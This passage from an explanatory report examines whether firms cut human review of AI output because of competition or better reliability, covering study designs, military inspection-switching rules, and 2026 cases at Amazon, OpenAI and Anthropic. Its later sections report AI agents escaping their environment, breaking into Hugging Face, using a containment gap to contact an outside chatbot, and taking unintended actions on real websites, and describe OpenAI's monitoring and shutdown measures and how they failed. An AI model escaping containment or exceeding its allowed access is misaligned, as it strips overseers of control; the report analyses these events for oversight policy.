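Researchers could adapt the New York design to AI by finding a group that uses the same AI for similar work but has no customers to lose. In software, teams that build tools for their own company could serve as the equivalent of the city garages. Suppose these internal teams and teams that sell to outside customers adopt the same new model. Over the next year, the review rate falls from 80% to 65% in the internal teams and from 80% to 50% in the teams that sell to outside customers. If both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without competition, better AI accounts for 15 points of the second group's fall and competition for the other 15.

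The study would need several kinds of records:

- which changes a person reviewed, and for how long
- which version of the model wrote each change, and when the team switched versions or turned on automated review
- the raw error rate, from an audit sample on a fixed mix of tasks
- how many close competitors each product has, when they entered or left, and how many customers the firm loses when it delivers late

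The study would also need about 63 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in how far review rates shifted, assuming those shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points across teams. Auditing 40 changes from each team would give about 2,500 per group, roughly enough to tell an error rate of 2% from one of 1%. But firms in the same market react to one another, so if all 63 teams in a group sold into only three markets, the study would have closer to three independent examples of competition than 63.

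An error in an internal tool probably does less harm than one that reaches customers, so the two groups could respond differently to better AI. Measuring effort as well as the review rate would help, because with the exponential catch function used earlier, halving the error rate lowers the optimal effort by 1.39 units however harmful an error is, as long as some review remains worthwhile. The review rate doesn't fall by a fixed amount, because the change depends on how many items are close to the point where review stops being worthwhile.

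Competition also changes reliability, which makes their effects on review harder to separate. A team with rivals may adopt better models sooner, write more automated tests or give its AI riskier work. If errors fall to 2% in the competing teams and 3% in the internal ones by the end of the year, part of the competing teams' larger drop in review is a sensible response to fewer errors. Researchers should report the whole difference between the two groups, which would measure competition's total effect on review. They should then report the difference that remains between teams with the same measured error rate, which would be a better estimate of how much review fell for the sake of speed.

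A sudden change in competition would make it easier to separate the effect of competition from that of reliability. When a rival closes down or two competitors merge, the pressure can change within weeks, while the model and the tests stay the same. The merger must not have happened because one firm's AI was unreliable. Comparing teams also cannot detect pressure that affects all of them. If the race among AI developers has made the whole industry hurry, internal teams will have cut review too, and the study will underestimate the effect of competition.

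A laboratory experiment could control both causes. Participants would review work in which researchers had planted errors, in 8% of items for half the participants and 4% for the rest. Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign people to work alone or race a partner for a prize, with the same average pay. They would record how long each person spent per item and how many errors they missed. If people who raced spent less time per item than people who worked alone at the same error rate, the cause would be competition. If people who worked alone spent less time when errors were rarer, the cause would be reliability. The experiment would not reproduce much of what firms face, such as losing a large customer, but it would include the solo players that the race experiment lacked.

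## Whether review returns when reliability falls

Comparing teams can show that pressure from rivals caused a cut in review, but not whether the firm could undo it. Answering that requires observing what the firm does when the conditions behind the cut change. In the reliability form of this reversal test, the AI starts making more errors while pressure from rivals stays the same. In the competition form, the pressure eases while the AI's error rate stays the same.

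### What each form can reveal

This example compares a monopolist with two competing firms, all using an AI that is wrong 4% of the time, with the exponential catch function and the costs used earlier. Each competitor loses $5 of business for every unit of review. One competitor could restore review without paying to replace reviewers. The other has dismissed its reviewers and would have to pay $4 per item to replace them, regardless of how much review it restored.

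| Firm | Review effort now | If the AI's error rate rises to 8% and rivals stay | If rivals leave and the error rate stays at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 2.77 | 4.16 | 2.77 |
| Competitor that can restore review freely | 1.39 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Competitor that must pay $4 per item to restore it | 1.39 | 2.77 | 1.39 |

When the AI makes twice as many errors, all three firms add the same 1.39 units of effort, so their response doesn't show whether rivals caused the original cut. It doesn't reveal the ratchet either, because the competitor that dismissed its reviewers saves $6.14 per item by restoring review, more than the $4 it has to pay.

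When the rivals leave, restoring review would save that firm only $3.07 per item, so it keeps review at 1.39 units, even though one more unit would avert about $7.87 of harm for $5 of reviewer time. The monopolist also keeps its level of review, but that level is justified because its last unit averts harm equal to its cost. If review stays low after rivals leave, an observer therefore still needs an audit sample to tell whether the low level is justified or the result of a ratchet.

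If replacing the reviewers cost $7 per item instead of $4, the firm would not restore review in either case. The reliability form can thus show that a firm fails to respond when its AI gets worse, which matters to its customers whatever the cause. But a hospital without competitors would also fail to respond if its radiologists had forgotten how to read scans unaided. A ratchet is directly observable only when pressure from rivals eases.

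### Inspection rules that work in both directions

Manufacturers have long had written rules for reducing inspection after a good record and restoring it after a bad one. Inspectors take a random sample from each batch of parts, called a lot, and accept or reject the whole lot on the result. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E, sets three levels of inspection: normal, reduced and tightened. Inspection starts at normal, and inspectors may move to reduced only if all of these conditions hold:

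- They have accepted at least the last ten lots, all under normal inspection.
- The samples from those lots contained no more defective items in total than a limit in the standard's tables.
- Production is running at a steady rate.
- The people responsible consider reduced inspection desirable.

Any one of the following is enough to send them back to normal:

- They reject a lot.
- A sample falls between the limit for accepting a lot and the limit for rejecting it. They accept that lot but inspect the next one normally.
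- Production becomes irregular or delayed.
- Other conditions warrant it.

Inspectors move from normal to tightened inspection if they reject two lots out of any five in a row, and they return to normal only after accepting five lots in a row. If they reject a total of five lots under tightened inspection, they stop using the procedure until the supplier has corrected the problem, then restart at the tightened level.

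Suppose the normal sample is 80 items, and inspectors accept a lot with up to two defective ones. The tightened sample is also 80, with a limit of one. The reduced sample is 32. With none or one defective, inspectors accept the lot, with three or more they reject it, and with two they accept it but return to normal. To qualify for reduced inspection, ten lots may have at most four defective items in their samples. One supplier's record might then look like this:

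| Lots | Inspection | Defective items in the samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Normal | 3 in total | All accepted, so inspection drops to reduced |
| 11–14 | Reduced | None or 1 in each | All accepted |
| 15 | Reduced | 2 | Accepted, but inspection returns to normal |
| 16 | Normal | 4 | Rejected |
| 17 | Normal | 1 | Accepted |
| 18 | Normal | 3 | Rejected, the second in three lots, so inspection becomes tightened |
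| 19–23 | Tightened | None or 1 in each | All accepted, so inspection returns to normal |
| 24–33 | Normal | 4 in total | All accepted, so inspection drops to reduced |

The supplier needed ten good lots to qualify for reduced inspection and went back to normal inspection after one doubtful sample. If its defect rate jumped from 1% to 5% during reduced inspection, each sample of 32 would have a 48% chance of triggering that change, so it would take about two lots on average. If the rate stayed at 1%, a false alarm would occur about once in 25 lots.

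The rule works because reduced inspection never falls to zero. A firm that stops reviewing AI output altogether has no sample that could trigger a return to review. The rule also takes the decision to resume normal inspection away from the manager who would have to explain the delay. Reducing inspection is partly a matter of judgement, but a rejected lot automatically restores normal inspection, whatever the supplier's rivals are doing.

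The Department of Defense later cancelled MIL-STD-105E. An editor's note to Yeung (2004), in *MIL-STD-105E Sample Size*, quotes a 2008 notice that refers buyers to two other standards. One is the civilian ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, and SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* gives the same chart of switches for it as for MIL-STD-105E. Under the other, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, a supplier can leave tightened inspection only after delivering five good lots and correcting the cause of the defects. The international standard ISO 2859-1, which descends from the same American rules, also switches in both directions.

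A firm could treat each day's AI-written changes as a lot, but these lots would only partly suit MIL-STD-105E. The standard calls for items in a lot to be made under essentially the same conditions, and for a series of lots to come from a stable process. A new model would break the series, so the firm should return to normal review with every major update. A company whose output triples in little more than a year also falls short of steady production. The standard is unsuitable where the acceptable defect rate is below one in 10,000, so it could help a firm control ordinary bugs but not a rare action that wipes a customer's account.

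### Amazon's disputed approval rule

Amazon may have added human review after a series of failures in March 2026. Early that month, some customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts on its shopping site and app. More than 22,000 people reported the problem, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several serious outages in a single week, one lasting six hours.

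On 10 March, Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly meeting. The Financial Times had obtained an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" and listed changes made with generative AI among the causes. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* notes that Amazon had always reviewed code, but a separate approval for AI-assisted work was new.

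Amazon denied parts of this. It told Fortune that only one of the incidents involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that in the one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. Wharton nevertheless treats the extra senior reviews as fact. Both accounts could be partly right if managers proposed the rule and then dropped it, or if a few teams adopted it on their own.

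If the rule did take effect, it is an example of the reliability form of the test, and human review increased. Nothing suggests that Amazon's competitors had become less of a threat. Amazon had cut another 16,000 jobs in January and planned to raise capital spending from $131 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2026, much of it for AI. But the outages don't show that its AI had become less reliable. They were escaped errors, and a company will have more escaped errors if it makes more changes with the same AI.

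Amazon's later statements don't settle what happened to the review rule. In June, the company's top security engineer argued that human approval breaks down when people have to give it over and over, according to *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026). In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) published a memo on what Amazon expects of its engineers. The memo tells them to adopt AI as soon as possible and says that long-term results are the best measure of their work. A memo about job expectations might not mention a review rule even if one were in force.

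The memo does show that the pressure to use AI continued. *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) points out that the memo recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are holding back. The memo also invites engineers to report work that AI does not help with. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that a team in Amazon's cloud business took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

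An approval rule like the one reported would take up a lot of senior engineers' time. If one senior engineer approves changes for six colleagues, and each colleague makes three AI-assisted changes a day, approvals take three hours a day at ten minutes per change. A firm could keep that up for a few weeks after an outage and then let the rule lapse, so a return to review is much stronger evidence if it is still in place a year later.

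### Pauses and restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, the companies that build the most capable models imposed several restrictions on themselves, which are better documented than Amazon's rule. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes the first, a small one on an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff saw the model behave in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring.

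The next restriction was much larger. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its new model Astra might be capable of dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes its response to both. Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then cleared each type of work individually. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.

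OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Previously, it had not closely monitored every run in which a model used tools. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system pages staff about the most serious alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The investigators also read the model's written reasoning, though Fortune (2026) notes that this doesn't always reflect a model's real goals.

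The new safeguards failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the system meant to keep it offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and nobody halted the run manually until two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff were about two hours late. More human review of alerts would not have helped much, because a person had already seen this one and the failure came afterwards.

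OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, attributes the second pause to weak improvements after the first incident. Work resumed on 1 October without internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

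Another restriction followed failed tests rather than an accident. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. Of all the cases, this is the closest to a measured drop in reliability. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause when safeguards were inadequate. On 9 October, it announced a narrower measure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. After its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

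| Restriction | Trigger | Temporary part | Part meant to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by July | Unwanted behaviour by a long-running model | No access to the model | New tests and continued monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability | Two-week pause in some training | Stronger isolation, wider automated monitoring, staff on call |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A model reached an outside chatbot | No training, evaluation or tool use for the most capable models | No internet access in frontier training |
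| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra's results in alignment tests | None | The planned release did not go ahead |
| Anthropic, October | Unintended actions on real websites | No live internet access in internal evaluations | Unclear |

Few of these measures restored human review. Cutting off a model's internet access limits the harm it can do, and pausing a run stops it from acting, but neither requires a person to check what the model did. The clearest increase in human review was OpenAI's duty to investigate serious alerts, but people see only what automated monitors send them. In terms of the review model, OpenAI mostly reduced the harm an error could do and the number of chances to make one.

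OpenAI has also proposed more checking by people before a training run continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It calls full safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, an aspiration. OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This system makes human review more useful, since a reviewer who finds a problem can act on it at once, but it doesn't increase how much people review.

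Competition did not ease during these months. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, between its two pauses. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios.

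The pauses are therefore evidence against the strongest version of the competitive explanation, in which a firm under competitive pressure can never restore a precaution. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" while a major rival carried on. But it acted only after its agents had broken into another company. The break-in led to a Senate investigation and would have made further incidents much more damaging to OpenAI. A firm whose errors stay hidden would not face that pressure to stop.

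The reversals also resemble the last step in MIL-STD-105E more than its earlier steps. In that last step, inspectors stop when batches keep failing tightened inspection, and restart at the tightened level. OpenAI likewise stopped after a serious failure and restarted under stricter conditions. No public rule committed it to more human review after a smaller failure, such as a bad week in an audit sample.

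### Accidents, better models and slow restarts

When a firm restores review after an accident, it shows that review can return, but not whether the earlier cut was a mistake. In the review model, a firm whose AI is wrong 2% of the time should catch only half of the errors, so it misses ten in every 1,000 items even when it reviews the right amount. Eventually one of those errors will be expensive and public. If the firm then doubles its review, it may be overreacting to a risk it had already judged correctly. It may also have learned that errors cost more than it thought, which would justify more review even if the AI is as reliable as before.

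Chance can also make a return to stricter review look more effective than it was. Suppose a firm's serious outages occur at random and average two a month. It will have five or more in about one month in 19, and managers are most likely to tighten review after such a month. The next month will average two outages whether or not they do. To learn whether the extra review helped, the firm would have to apply it to a random half of its changes.

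The opposite result, in which review stays low, is just as easy to misread. For example, the competitor that puts 1.39 units of review into each item can restore review freely. If its rivals leave but its AI's error rate also falls from 4% to 2%, the right effort is still 1.39 units, so review stays low even though there is no ratchet. Models improve so often that anyone who waits a year for review to return will usually be comparing two different AI systems. The competition form therefore needs a fixed mix of tasks and an audit sample at both the start and end of the wait.

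Restoring review takes time and money even in firms that have never faced a rival. If hiring and training reviewers takes six months, low review three months after the pressure eases doesn't show that the cut is permanent. Job advertisements and training budgets could show sooner whether the firm plans to restore review. If restoring it would cost more than the harm it would prevent, leaving it low is then a sensible decision. It is still a ratchet if competition caused the original cut, but forcing the firm to rehire might waste money. Preventing other firms from dismissing their reviewers is a better remedy.

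None of the 2026 cases shows review returning because competition eased, since rivals kept up the pressure throughout. Waymo's freeway suspension doesn't either, because failures on the road prompted it. An agreement among developers to slow down together would be a closer example. Sam Altman discussed a coordinated pause at an OpenAI staff meeting in September, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought that rivals might be hard to persuade. TechSpot adds that Altman's support for a similar call from Anthropic's chief executive has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

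If such an agreement took hold, Anthropic would be a good place to look for a ratchet. Its staff read only about 50 flagged transcripts a week, and they would have time to read more once the company had less to lose by moving slowly. They might still be reading 50 a year later, even though the models in use had not changed and an audit of random transcripts showed that reading more would prevent enough harm to justify the effort. That would be a ratchet if the company had cut its reading to keep up with rivals, but a shortage of review from the start if it had never read more than 50.
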